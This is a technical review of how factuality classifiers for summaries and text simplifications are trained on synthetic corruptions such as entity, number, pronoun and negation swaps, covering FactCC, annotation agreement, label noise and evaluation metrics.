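# Training factuality classifiers on synthetic errors: pronoun, number, negation and masked-word corruptions

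## What a factuality classifier does and why labelled errors are scarce

A factuality classifier is a model that takes a source text and an output derived from it, and labels the output as faithful to the source or erroneous. The source may be a news article, a medical abstract or a single sentence; the output may be a summary, a translation or a simplified version. Programs that write such outputs sometimes add, drop or alter information, and the faulty text often reads as smoothly as correct text. A classifier (or detector) lets developers look for these errors without having a person reread every pair. Training one requires many labelled examples of errors, which are scarce. Researchers have therefore created examples by having a program edit correct text, by rule or with a language model, and training the classifier on the altered copies.

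In a constructed example, the source sentence is "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." The output "By March the trial had 340 patients, according to Dr Okafor" is faithful, but changing "340" to "430" would make it unfaithful. Some detectors give a single label to the whole output, while others mark the unfaithful sentence or words.

### Faithfulness and truth

Despite its name, a factuality classifier compares the output with the source, not with the world. Suppose Dr Okafor misspoke in the constructed example and the trial really had 430 patients. The output with 340 would still be faithful because it matches the source, and the output with the true figure of 430 would be unfaithful. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between accuracy and consistency. They count a summary as accurate but inconsistent with the document if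 it adds correct background that the document lacks.

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, give the two failures separate names. Their source sentence describes autonomous vehicles as a focus of current research. A rewriting in which researchers are "not at all" interested contradicts the source, and they call this a faithfulness hallucination. A rewriting that describes autonomous vehicles as able to fly contradicts general knowledge, and they call this a factuality hallucination. ("Hallucination" is the field's usual word for content without support.)

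Researchers disagree about whether a summary makes an error when it adds true information that is not in the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, but they also found that over 90% of the information the models added from outside the article was wrong. Laban and colleagues cite that finding to justify counting every unsupported addition, true or false, as an inconsistency.

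### Kinds and degrees of error

An intrinsic error garbles information that is in the source, and an extrinsic error adds information that is not there. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with a report of an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. One summary moves the quake to central Italy, which is intrinsic, and adds at least seven deaths that the article does not mention, which is extrinsic. The paper classifies errors by whether the source contradicts the statement or does not address it. Maynez and colleagues classify them by where the material comes from, so they count a made-up first name as extrinsic even though the article gives the right one. The two tests can classify a wrong number differently. Writing 430 for 340 is intrinsic under the first test because it contradicts the source,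 but extrinsic under the second because the figure came from outside the source.

Neither term covers missing information. Models that rewrite sentences in plainer language tend to shorten them, which can leave information out, so *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-category scheme that covers omissions.

| Category | Example from Devaraj and colleagues | Constructed example |
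|---|---|---|
| Insertion: information added | "I went on a trip last week" becomes "I went on a trip to Alaska last week" | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 340 patients in two countries by March." |
| Deletion: information left out | "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it" | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled patients." |
| Substitution: information altered | A shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes one with 200 of each | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 430 patients by March." |

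A sentence can contain several faults, so each pair receives a separate severity level in every category. Level 0 means no change or a trivial one, level 1 means a real change that keeps the main idea, level 2 means a change that loses it, and −1 marks gibberish. The level depends on an edit's effect, not its length. Removing the titles of two records from a sentence about the musician Mayfield's message songs was a level 1 deletion. Removing only the words "in the Modified Version" from a rule about adding cover texts was a level 2 deletion, because the permission then seemed to extend to the unmodified version too. A change above level 0 need not be a mistake for the user, since simplifying involves leaving things out. Devaraj and colleagues say they use "error" as shorthand for changes that some systems may accept.

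### The cost and uncertainty of labels

Devaraj and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $10 an hour to apply the scheme. Candidates first had to label ten sentence pairs with at least 75% accuracy. Three workers then labelled each pair. The researchers used the majority label for each category and dropped a pair from any category where all three workers disagreed. Between 95% and 96% of examples had a majority label.

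That figure makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Most pairs contain no insertion or substitution, so workers will often agree by answering 0. Two people who each answered 0 for a random 90% of pairs would still be expected to agree at least 81% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this chance agreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement among annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Devaraj and colleagues used the ordinal version, which treats confusing level 0 with level 2 as a larger disagreement than confusing it with level 1. On sentence pairs from the simplification datasets, alpha was 0.639 for deletion, 0.425 for insertion and 0.200 for substitution. They suggest that the large majority of zeros may explain the low value for substitution. Even so, a substitution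 label from this procedure is weak evidence about any single pair.

Other projects have also struggled to get consistent labels. Vendeville and colleagues had five annotators label the same 104 simplifications. For the group of errors that includes contradictions of the source, Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.02. They also included eight repeated items, on which one annotator's consistency rate was 0.56. Laban and colleagues report that most datasets rely on three crowd judgements per summary, although some work found that high agreement takes as many as eight.

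Some of the disagreement arises because the question is ambiguous, not because workers are careless. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, describe an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket, and a summary which says he has won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that the jacket stands for a Masters win will find the summary fully supported. About 9% of the sentences in their benchmark depended on outside knowledge in this way. Experts can settle such cases, but it takes extra work. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked which summary sentences were ambiguous, and two experts then made the final decision on each. The resulting dataset has a kappa of about 0.73.

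Annotators also pass summaries that contain errors. A summary normally counts as faithful only if every sentence in it is. To test whether people follow this rule, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models rate each sentence separately. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average sentence rating more closely than the lowest one, whichever model did the rating; results on the other two were mixed. They then picked out summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged a sentence. A human reviewer confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. A "faithful" label on a whole summary may therefore mean only that most of it is faithful.

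Annotators also need time to read. Maynez and colleagues judged summaries of 500 articles from a test set of 11,334 because annotating the full set would have cost too much. Ding and colleagues found that the slowest step was locating the relevant evidence in the source, so they built a tool to highlight it. Laban and colleagues report that datasets in this field typically have no more than about two thousand labelled summaries.

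### Rare errors and how to score a detector

Much of that labour goes into labelling pairs without errors. In the test portions of two standard simplification datasets, Wikilarge and Newsela, workers for Devaraj and colleagues found level 2 substitutions in 0.9% and 0.8% of pairs. At those rates, collecting 1,000 of these severe substitutions would require labelling more than 110,000 pairs, or over 330,000 judgements with three workers per pair. Outputs of weak models contain more errors, but there are fewer to collect as models improve. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, 32% of sentences from the small model Qwen3-8B were unfaithful, compared with about 6% from the much stronger GPT-5.

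Devaraj and colleagues had another 1,004 pairs annotated for training, some from the datasets and some from the outputs of two simplification models. The usable labels were as follows:

| Category | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 823 | 104 | 40 |
| Deletion | 413 | 356 | 204 |
| Substitution | 810 | 110 | 33 |

Deletions are plentiful, but a detector of severe substitutions would have 33 examples to learn from.

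Such counts also make accuracy, the share of correct answers, a poor measure. A program that answered "level 0" to every substitution question would find no errors, yet it would be right on 810 of these 953 pairs, an accuracy of 85%.

Researchers therefore score each class separately. Precision for level 2 is the share of pairs the detector labels level 2 that really are level 2. Recall is the share of true level 2 pairs that it labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and is low whenever either of them is low. If a detector labels 50 pairs level 2 and is correct on 11 of them, its precision is 11/50 (22%), its recall is 11/33 (33%), and its F1 is about 0.27. The program that always assigns level 0 has an F1 of 0.92 for level 0 and 0 for both levels of real error.

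Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls of all classes. For the constant answer it is (100% + 0% + 0%)/3, or 33%. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls this measure macro recall and shows that any blind guesser scores 1/n with n classes, so 33% here means no skill. Suppose the imaginary detector also recognises 700 of the 810 pairs at level 0 and 44 of the 110 at level 1. Its plain accuracy is 79%, worse than the constant answer, but its balanced accuracy is 53%. Opitz also points out that recall within a class does not change when that class becomes rarer in the test data, but precision and F1 do. An F1 score from a test set full of errors is therefore not comparable with one from a set where errors are rare.

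### Encoders, masked words and fine-tuning

Most detectors in this line of research start from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns each word or word piece of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it in context. The best known is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), built at Google, in which a word's vector depends on the words on both sides of it. The input can be a pair of texts in one sequence: a special classification symbol, the source, a separator, then the output. The vector for each word of the output can thus depend on every word of the source, and vice versa, which suits the task of comparing the two texts. The sequence can hold at most 512 word pieces, so a long source does not fit in full. The smaller version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019)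 kept this architecture in *RoBERTa* and trained it for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16.

A masked language model is pretrained to predict hidden words of a text from the rest. If "enrolled" is hidden in the constructed sentence, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one to "recruited" and a low one to "eaten". Training then raises the probability of the original word. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the word pieces at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word piece, and left 10% unchanged, because the mask symbol never occurs in later use and the model should not depend on seeing it. Liu and colleagues made a new selection each time a text came up in training. No one has to label anything, because the original text supplies the answers.

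Fine-tuning adapts the encoder to a particular task. The developer adds a classification head, which in BERT is a single matrix W with one row per label. Multiplying W by C, the final vector of the classification symbol, gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and adjusts the whole encoder along with the head. For three severity levels and vectors of 768 numbers, the head adds only 2,304 new weights, so nearly all of the model's weights start from their pretrained values. Devaraj and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa this way, with a separate classifier for each of insertion, deletion and substitution. *LettuceDetect* (2025) still uses this approach, applying ModernBERT, a newer encoder of the same family, to answers that a language model writes from retrieved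 documents.

### Planting errors in correct text

A pretrained encoder reduces the need for labelled data, but 33 severe substitutions are still very few. Huang and colleagues call human-labelled data for this task "exceedingly expensive" in money and time, and describe a way around the shortage that several groups, including the one that built the detector FactCC, had used by 2020. Correct text is plentiful, and a program can introduce errors into it. If the program changes 340 to 730 in the constructed sentence and pairs the result with the original, it creates an example of a substitution that no worker had to find. An automatic edit of this kind is called a corruption, and the result is a synthetic error, as opposed to the natural errors that people and text-generating models make. Devaraj and colleagues used corruptions for insertion and substitution, the two categories with few errors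 in their training data, and trained the deletion classifier only on annotated pairs. The label on a synthetic error records which edit the program made, but no reader has confirmed that the edit changed the meaning.

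## Turning correct sentences into labelled errors

A program that plants errors can also produce faithful examples, because it labels each result according to the edit. An edit meant to preserve the meaning gives a faithful example, and an edit meant to change it gives an erroneous one. Suppose that the constructed sentence about Dr Okafor's trial comes from a long article. The program could pair the whole article with each of these outputs:

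| Edit | Output (constructed) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." | Faithful |
| Paraphrase | "According to Dr Okafor, 340 patients had joined the trial by March." | Faithful |
| Name swap | "Dr Lindqvist said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." | Erroneous |
| Number swap | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 12 patients by March." | Erroneous |
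| Negation | "Dr Okafor said the trial had not enrolled 340 patients by March." | Erroneous |

Once the program exists, additional examples cost very little.

### The FactCC pipeline

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used this procedure to train the detector FactCC, and several later projects reused their edits. They first studied the output of summarisation models and found that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, so they wrote edits to imitate these. Their method needs only a collection of articles, in this case from the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, with no summaries or annotations. In outline, it works as follows:

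```
for each article:
    s = a random sentence from the article
    add (article, s) to faithful
    for each meaning-preserving edit f:
        add (article, f(s)) to faithful

for each (article, t) in faithful:
    for each meaning-changing edit g:
        add (article, g(t)) to erroneous

for each sentence in faithful and erroneous:
    duplicate or delete random words
```

The meaning-preserving edit is back-translation. A machine translation system translates the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and then back into English, which usually changes the wording but not the content. The meaning-changing edits swap a name, number or pronoun, or negate a verb, and each erroneous example contains one such edit. The detector is a BERT model with a two-way classification head. It receives the whole article along with the edited sentence, because a summary sentence may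 draw on several passages.

The training set has 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them erroneous. If all four kinds of meaning-changing edit could be applied to every sentence, there would be four erroneous examples for each faithful one. The nearly even split suggests that many sentences had nothing to edit, such as a number or a pronoun, or that the researchers discarded some of the output.

### Why faithful examples need edits too

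Summarisation models reword their sources, so a detector has to learn to accept rewording. Without back-translation, every faithful example would be an exact copy of a source sentence, and every erroneous one would differ from the source. A detector could then do almost perfectly in training by looking for an exact match, but in use it would reject every faithful paraphrase. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine whether a text is faithful.

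Kryściński and colleagues apply the meaning-changing edits to back-translated sentences as well as to originals, so translated wording occurs in both classes. Machine-translated English can have recognisable patterns, and if only faithful examples were back-translated, a detector could rely on those patterns as another shortcut to identifying faithful sentences.

The random duplications and deletions, known as token noise, also go into both classes. One noisy example begins "Snow was was predicted". The researchers added the noise because text-generating models make similar slips, and a detector should not mistake clumsy text for false text. If only the erroneous examples were noisy, the detector would learn to treat noise as a sign of error. But the noise can also make a label wrong. Deleting "340" from the constructed sentence leaves it faithful, if odd, but deleting "not" from the negated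 version restores the original meaning while the example is still labelled "erroneous".

Researchers still take care to keep the correct and corrupted examples alike in style. *TrueBrief* (2026) trains summarisation models, not detectors, to prefer a correct summary over a damaged copy. The damaged copy keeps the style and vocabulary of the original, and less controlled damage made the training less effective.

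### FactCC's original results

Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC, which was trained on synthetic errors, on 503 sentences from model-generated summaries that they had labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy was 74.15%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by people for whether one sentence implies the other, and got 51.51%. BERT trained on the fact-checking dataset FEVER reached 52.07%. Training on human-labelled data from related tasks therefore helped very little on this test.

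The test set has 441 faithful sentences and only 62 unfaithful ones, so each unfaithful sentence counts for 0.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy. When Kryściński and colleagues published the paper at a conference in 2020, they reported scores of 72.65% for FactCC and 51.39% for the MNLI model. They note on their code page that they had repaired some misaligned examples and recomputed the scores, which probably explains the change. A drop of 1.5 points equals about two unfaithful sentences and hardly affects the gap of more than 20 points between the two models.

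FactCC's advantage was much smaller in a second experiment. Each item paired one source sentence with a correct and an incorrect claim, and the model had to give the correct claim the higher probability. FactCC chose wrongly in 30.0% of cases and the MNLI model in 32.1%. The MNLI model was trained on short sentence pairs rather than full news articles, which may explain part of the large gap in the main test. The 2020 version also tests both models on more heavily reworded BBC summaries, where the MNLI model did better.

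FactCC also relied on human labels. Kryściński and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and kept the one that did best on another 931 human-labelled sentences. They had tried to collect more labels through crowdsourcing, but the workers disagreed too often for their labels to be reliable. In all, they used only 1,434 human labels, compared with a million synthetic examples, but they relied on those labels both to choose the model and to measure its performance.

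Synthetic data can also supply more detailed labels, because the program can record where it made each edit and which source sentence it started from. Kryściński and colleagues used these records to train a second version, FactCCX, which highlights the suspect words and the relevant passage in the article. Its balanced accuracy was 72.88%. With the highlights, crowd workers took an average of 178 seconds per judgement instead of 225, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

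### Which text to edit

FactCC's examples start as sentences copied from the source. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, instead corrupted human-written summaries of the same news articles. They trained a model to repair errors, but it also works as a detector, because changing a summary counts as classifying it as unfaithful. Human-written summaries are more like model summaries than copied sentences are, because they condense and combine parts of the article. However, copied sentences are certain to be faithful before they are corrupted.

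Another approach is to corrupt the source and leave the output unchanged. If the figure in the article about Dr Okafor's trial is changed to 250, the unedited sentence with 340 becomes unfaithful to it. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) uses both approaches. A language model is first told to write a faithful summary. It then either corrupts the summary's sentences, with a separate instruction for each type of error, or writes a corrupted version of the article. In the second case, the summary's wording cannot reveal the label, because the same summary can appear with either label.

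### One edit or several

Cao, Dong and colleagues made at most one edit per summary. *FRED* (2025), a project on errors in financial text, has language models insert more errors into longer passages, with error types drawn at random from a fixed list. If a single edit leaves the meaning unchanged, the example is wrongly labelled as an error. Inserting several errors makes this less likely, but it also makes the example easier, because the detector needs to find only one of them to classify the passage correctly.

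### What share to corrupt

Half of FactCC's examples are erroneous. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) also corrupted half of their summaries, by swapping one name or other entity in each. Cao, Dong and colleagues corrupted each summary with a probability of 0.3 to match the error rate of real summarisation models, which gave them 85,583 corrupted summaries out of 287,227.

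The evidence for the 30% figure is thin. Cao, Dong and colleagues took it from a separate group, Cao, Wei and colleagues, who judged 100 headline-like summaries of single sentences in *Faithful to the Original* (2017). The summaries came from an older kind of model, and 27 were false and 5 too incomplete to judge. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reports a similar rate for summaries of whole articles, with consistency problems in 60 of 200. In the FactCC test set, however, only 62 of 503 sentences (12%) are unfaithful. This rate may be lower because it is per sentence rather than per summary. If each sentence in a three-sentence summary has an independent 12% chance of being wrong, about a third of such summaries will contain an error.

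The share of erroneous sentences in the training data matters because a classifier also learns how common errors are. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sentence is unfaithful are the odds before reading it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. In training data that is half erroneous, the starting odds are 1 to 1. In the FactCC test set they are 62 to 441, or about 1 to 7. A detector with accurate probabilities on the training data would therefore overstate the odds of an error about sevenfold on the test set, even if synthetic errors looked exactly like natural ones. If it gave a sentence a 50% chance of being unfaithful, the true chance would be about 12%. Training on data that is 30% erroneous would reduce the overstatement to about threefold. Users would notice the resulting false alarms, but balanced accuracy does not reveal the problem because it gives both classes equal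 weight.

### The two assumptions behind every label

Whatever the design, the labels are right only if the starting text is faithful and the edit changes its meaning. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, point out that such work assumes both.

The first assumption can fail badly for human-written summaries. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the BBC journalists' own summaries as well as the models'. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. These summaries are the articles' opening sentences, which the dataset separates from the rest, and they often contain facts that the rest does not repeat. A program that labelled them all faithful would be wrong about three quarters of the time. Labels on the corrupted examples would be wrong less often, since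 a corrupted version of an unfaithful summary is usually still unfaithful.

CNN/DailyMail summaries are more reliable, but many also make unsupported claims. For *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022), researchers edited human-written summaries wherever the article did not support them. About 90% of their final BBC summaries needed such edits, compared with 30% for CNN/DailyMail. If the 30% rate held for the 201,644 summaries that Cao, Dong and colleagues left untouched, about 60,000 of their "clean" examples would contain unsupported material.

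Copying sentences from the source avoids this problem, but back-translation can reintroduce it. Kryściński and colleagues give an example of a successful paraphrase in which "bribery charges" against three officials become "bribery allegations". An allegation does not always lead to a formal charge, so a strict reader might not accept the two sentences as equivalent.

The second assumption fails when an edited sentence is still faithful to the article. In the constructed example, the name swap attributes the enrolment figure to Dr Lindqvist. If Dr Lindqvist gives the same figure elsewhere in the article, the new sentence is faithful, but the program still labels it erroneous. Such wrong labels are called label noise. FactCC's swapping rule can produce them because it ensures that the two names differ but doesn't ensure that the new sentence is false.

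*Falsesum* (2022) gives an idea of how common mislabelled examples can be. It uses a trained model, rather than swapping rules, to fill gaps in summaries with incorrect material. A manual check of 200 examples found that about 86% of the supposed intrinsic errors and 81% of the extrinsic ones were inconsistent with the source. In some of the others, the model had filled the gap with the original phrase or one too close to it. A RoBERTa classifier still learned well from the data, so label noise at this level need not ruin training.

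Trying to remove all the noise can make the examples less realistic. *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (2022) describes a trade-off between ensuring that an example is inconsistent and keeping it relevant to the article. A drastic edit is almost certainly wrong, but it may not resemble anything a summarisation model would write. One of FactCC's name swaps produced "Charlton coach Bordeaux", replacing the coach's name with that of a French city. The label is reliable, but a detector could reject the sentence without using the article.

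### Testing metrics with the same edits

Researchers also use corruptions to test automatic metrics, which give a summary a score instead of a label. In *GO FIGURE* (2020), Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues inserted up to one, two or three errors into 500 human-written summaries from each of three datasets. A metric that measures faithfulness should give lower scores as the errors accumulate. This test needs a weaker assumption than training does, because the original summary may contain errors as long as it is at least as faithful as the corrupted copy.

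The test exposed a weakness in ROUGE-L, a common metric based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On BBC summaries with negated verbs and similar errors, its average score rose from 9.42 to 9.55 as the maximum number of errors increased from one to three. However, with a maximum of one error, the program could change a name or other entity in only 59% of the BBC summaries, so many of the supposedly corrupted texts were unchanged.

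A metric could pass the test and still fail on natural errors. FEQA generates questions from a summary and checks the answers against the source. Its average score on BBC summaries fell, as it should, from 27.9 without corruption to 15.8 with up to three entity errors. But on 250 model-written summaries that people had annotated for errors, its score barely correlated with the level of error (0.04). Gabriel and colleagues concluded that metrics still need testing on human-annotated data.

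## Replacing names with pronouns

FactCC's meaning-changing edits swap one detail for another or reverse a claim, but none of them adds information, as simplified texts often do. Among the Newsela test pairs annotated for Devaraj and colleagues, 20.2% had a level 1 insertion and 11.1% had a level 2 insertion, compared with 6.3% and 0.3% for Wikilarge. A rule that produces insertions is hard to write because the program would have to invent something that fits the sentence. Deleting information is much easier, so Devaraj and colleagues had their program do that and then swap the two texts. The shortened text becomes the source, and the original sentence becomes an output with added information.

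### From deletion to insertion

One version of the method works on people's names. The program takes a sentence from the simplification data, finds each person's name and replaces one of them with a pronoun. The new sentence no longer identifies that person, so the pair is a deletion. The program then exchanges the two sentences and labels the pair a level 1 insertion. Applied to the constructed sentence, the steps are:

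| Stage | Source (constructed) | Output (constructed) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the replacement | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." | "She said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." | Deletion |
| After the exchange | "She said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." | Level 1 insertion |

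The program replaces names one at a time, so a sentence with three names yields three pairs. Only the exchanged pairs go into the training data, because the annotated pairs already include plenty of deletions. The fixed label of level 1 fits the annotation scheme, in which a proper noun missing from the source is an example of a small insertion.

The exchange helps because the output is an unedited sentence, so a detector cannot find the error by looking for odd wording there. But the program has edited the source, and that can reveal the label. The synthetic insertion set has 1,167 pairs at level 1 and 1,167 at level 2, all made by exchanging texts. Its 823 pairs at level 0 are all annotated simplifications. In an exchanged pair, the output repeats the source almost word for word and adds something, whereas real simplifications often reword or shorten the source. A detector could therefore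 do well on this set by learning to spot near-copies.

### Removing phrases and setting the severity

The other version deletes a phrase rather than a name, and again swaps the texts. A phrase can range from a date to most of the sentence, so the program needs a way to set the severity level. Devaraj and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing the BERT vectors of their words. For each word in the output, the program finds the most similar word in the source, and the average of these similarities is the precision, P. The same calculation from source to output gives the recall, R. P and R are combined into an F1 score, which doesn't change when the texts are swapped.

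| BERTScore | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Level 1 insertion |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Level 2 insertion |
| Any other score | Pair discarded |

Devaraj and colleagues chose these limits based on the distribution of scores in their annotated pairs. The gap between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps the two levels well apart, but it also excludes borderline cases from the classifier's synthetic data.

A simplified calculation shows how much text a phrase must contain to reach each level. Suppose that every word the two texts share scores 1 and every inserted word scores 0. If the source keeps m of the output's n words, then P = m/n, R = 1 and F1 = 2m/(m + n). For the constructed sentence, which has 11 words, this gives:

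| Phrase removed | Words left in the source | Simplified score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "by March" | 9 | 0.90 | Discarded |
| "had enrolled 340 patients by March" | 5 | 0.63 | Level 1 |
| "the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March" | 3 | 0.43 | Discarded |
| "said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March" | 2 | 0.31 | Level 2 |

Real scores would differ, because an inserted word is usually somewhat similar to a word in the source. But the calculation suggests that severity here depends largely on length. Under these assumptions, the inserted words must make up 33% to 57% of the output for level 1 and 75% to 89% for level 2. In the level 2 example, the source is only a name, "Dr Okafor", rather than a sentence.

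The human labels do not follow length in this way. On Newsela, outputs with a level 1 insertion were on average 19% shorter than their sources, because the editors had cut other material. Outputs with a level 2 insertion were 38% shorter, about the same as outputs with no insertion (39%). Severe insertions can also be short. One Newsela source describes Mutanabbi Street as "a hotbed of dissent", and the simplified version describes it as a place where protest marches are held. Annotators labelled this a level 2 insertion. Removing a phrase and swapping the texts cannot produce such a pair, because the new information comes from rewording.

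The method also misses short phrases that change the meaning of a whole sentence. Deleting "in the Modified Version" removes only four of the 39 words in the rule about cover texts, yet annotators rated the deletion level 2. If the texts were exchanged, the simplified score would be 0.95, and the program would discard the pair.

Devaraj and colleagues also measured how well BERTScore tracks the human severity labels. They used a rank correlation, which equals −1 if severity always rises as similarity falls, and 0 if there is no such tendency. It was −0.748 for deletions but only −0.400 for insertions. BERTScore may work better than the second figure suggests on exchanged pairs, where the insertion is the only change, because natural pairs often contain deletions that also lower the score. Although the severity labels are crude, the synthetic pairs did help the insertion classifier.

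### Wrong pronouns and wrong names

Two of FactCC's edits look similar to this method but imitate different errors. The pronoun swap of Kryściński and colleagues replaces one pronoun with another of the same grammatical kind, such as one possessive with another. In their example, "his estranged wife Mona Dotcom" becomes "your estranged wife Mona Dotcom". The entity swap replaces a name with a different one from the article. The table compares these edits with the two directions of the name replacement:

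| Edit | Constructed example | Error it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Name to pronoun | "Dr Okafor said" becomes "She said" | The output no longer identifies the speaker |
| Pronoun to name (after the exchange) | "She said" becomes "Dr Okafor said" | The output names someone the source sentence does not |
| Pronoun swap | "her trial" becomes "his trial" | The pronoun refers to the wrong person |
| Entity swap | "Dr Okafor said" becomes "Dr Lindqvist said" | The output credits the wrong person |

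Summarisation models do mix up the people in an article. Kryściński and colleagues quote an article about the blues guitarist B.B. King, in which Angela Moore, his daughter's publicist, reports that King is back home with his grandchildren. In a model's summary, Moore was "back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren". Another article reports the arrest of Nyia Parler, whose quadriplegic son was left in the woods for days. The summary describes Parler as the quadriplegic man.

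In both cases, the model confused two people who were closely connected in the article. An entity swap picks a replacement at random from all the people, places and institutions in the article, which is how it produced "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Some pronoun swaps are also too easy to detect. News reports seldom address the reader, so a detector could reject "your estranged wife" without consulting the article. Changing "his" to "her" would make a harder example.

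Some wrong pronouns can be spotted only by reading the whole summary. Suppose the source attributes an enrolment figure to Dr Okafor, a woman, and a constructed summary reads: "Dr Lindqvist runs the clinic. She said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." The second sentence is acceptable by itself, but after the first it credits the figure to Dr Lindqvist. FactCC checks each summary sentence separately, and Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle such errors, which they call coreference errors. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing.

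### Lost and added names in real simplifications

Studies of simplification errors use "coreference error" more narrowly, for a missing name. Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, apply it when a pronoun or vague description replaces a name critical to the main idea. In one of their examples, the source reports that President Barack Obama is expected to choose the site for his library within two months. The simplified version begins the same way but continues "he will choose a new library", without identifying "he".

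The frequency of these errors depends on the model and the data. Wu and Arase had annotators mark errors in simplifications of 300 sentences from each of three datasets. Control-T5, a model fine-tuned for simplification, made 104 coreference errors, 96 of them on Newsela and eight on the other two datasets. GPT-4 made far fewer, at most 47 in 1,200 outputs, or fewer than 4 per 100. Those outputs included simplifications from a fourth dataset and contained 285 errors of all kinds, of which 238 were words that were too difficult or that changed the meaning.

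Newsela's editors rewrite entire articles, which helps explain the difference between datasets. A pronoun in a simplified sentence may refer to someone named in the sentence before. When researchers split the articles into sentence pairs, the pairs lose that context, and a model trained on them can learn to replace names with pronouns that refer to nobody. Wu and Arase suspect that Control-T5 overfitted to this feature of the data. Devaraj and colleagues noticed the same pattern in an older model, Dress, whose level 1 errors were mainly short deletions, especially names or other noun phrases turned into pronouns.

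In *Dancing Between Success and Failure*, Heineman, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied simplifications of long Wikipedia sentences by people and by several models, including GPT-3.5, and found coreference errors in so few sentences that the rate rounded to 0%. But losing a reference can be serious. In one example from their guidelines, the source sentence describes what would follow if glycolysis, the process by which cells break down sugar, had evolved relatively late. The simplified version drops that clause and starts with "It", so the reader cannot tell what the sentence is about. The guidelines rate this error as major, the highest of three levels. A missing personal name can confuse a reader just as much. Always assigning level 1 ignores these differences in severity.

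In a more recent study, Vendeville and colleagues analysed scientific abstracts that large language models had simplified. They have no category for coreference, so the study does not provide a comparable rate. A lost name would probably count as a loss of important content, which they found in 19.56% of annotations, or as overgeneralisation (11.51%). An added name could count as out-of-scope generation, their term for new and unimportant facts (15.72%). All three categories also cover many errors unrelated to names.

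These studies give some idea of how often models lose names, but the exchanged pairs imitate added names, which none of the studies counts separately. Heineman and colleagues describe one case where the source mentions "his second term" after an election victory over Viorica Dăncilă without naming the winner, and GPT-3.5 added the name Klaus Iohannis. They cite this as an example of effective elaboration, but an exchanged pair with the same change would be labelled "level 1 insertion".

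### When the label is wrong

The program also has to choose a pronoun, and Devaraj and colleagues give no rule for this. The constructed sentence doesn't show whether Dr Okafor is a man or a woman. A wrong guess does no harm in that sentence, since "He said" and "She said" both leave out the name. But if the original were "Dr Okafor said her trial had enrolled 340 patients by March" and the program wrote "He said her trial had enrolled 340 patients by March", the new source would seem to involve two people. After the exchange, the pair would contain a substitution as well as an insertion.

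Replacing a name with a pronoun sometimes removes no information. In the made-up sentence "Dr Okafor's trial had enrolled 340 patients by March, Okafor said", the program could change the second mention to "she said". Readers would still take "she" to mean Dr Okafor. The exchanged pair would therefore contain no real insertion, but its label would still be level 1.

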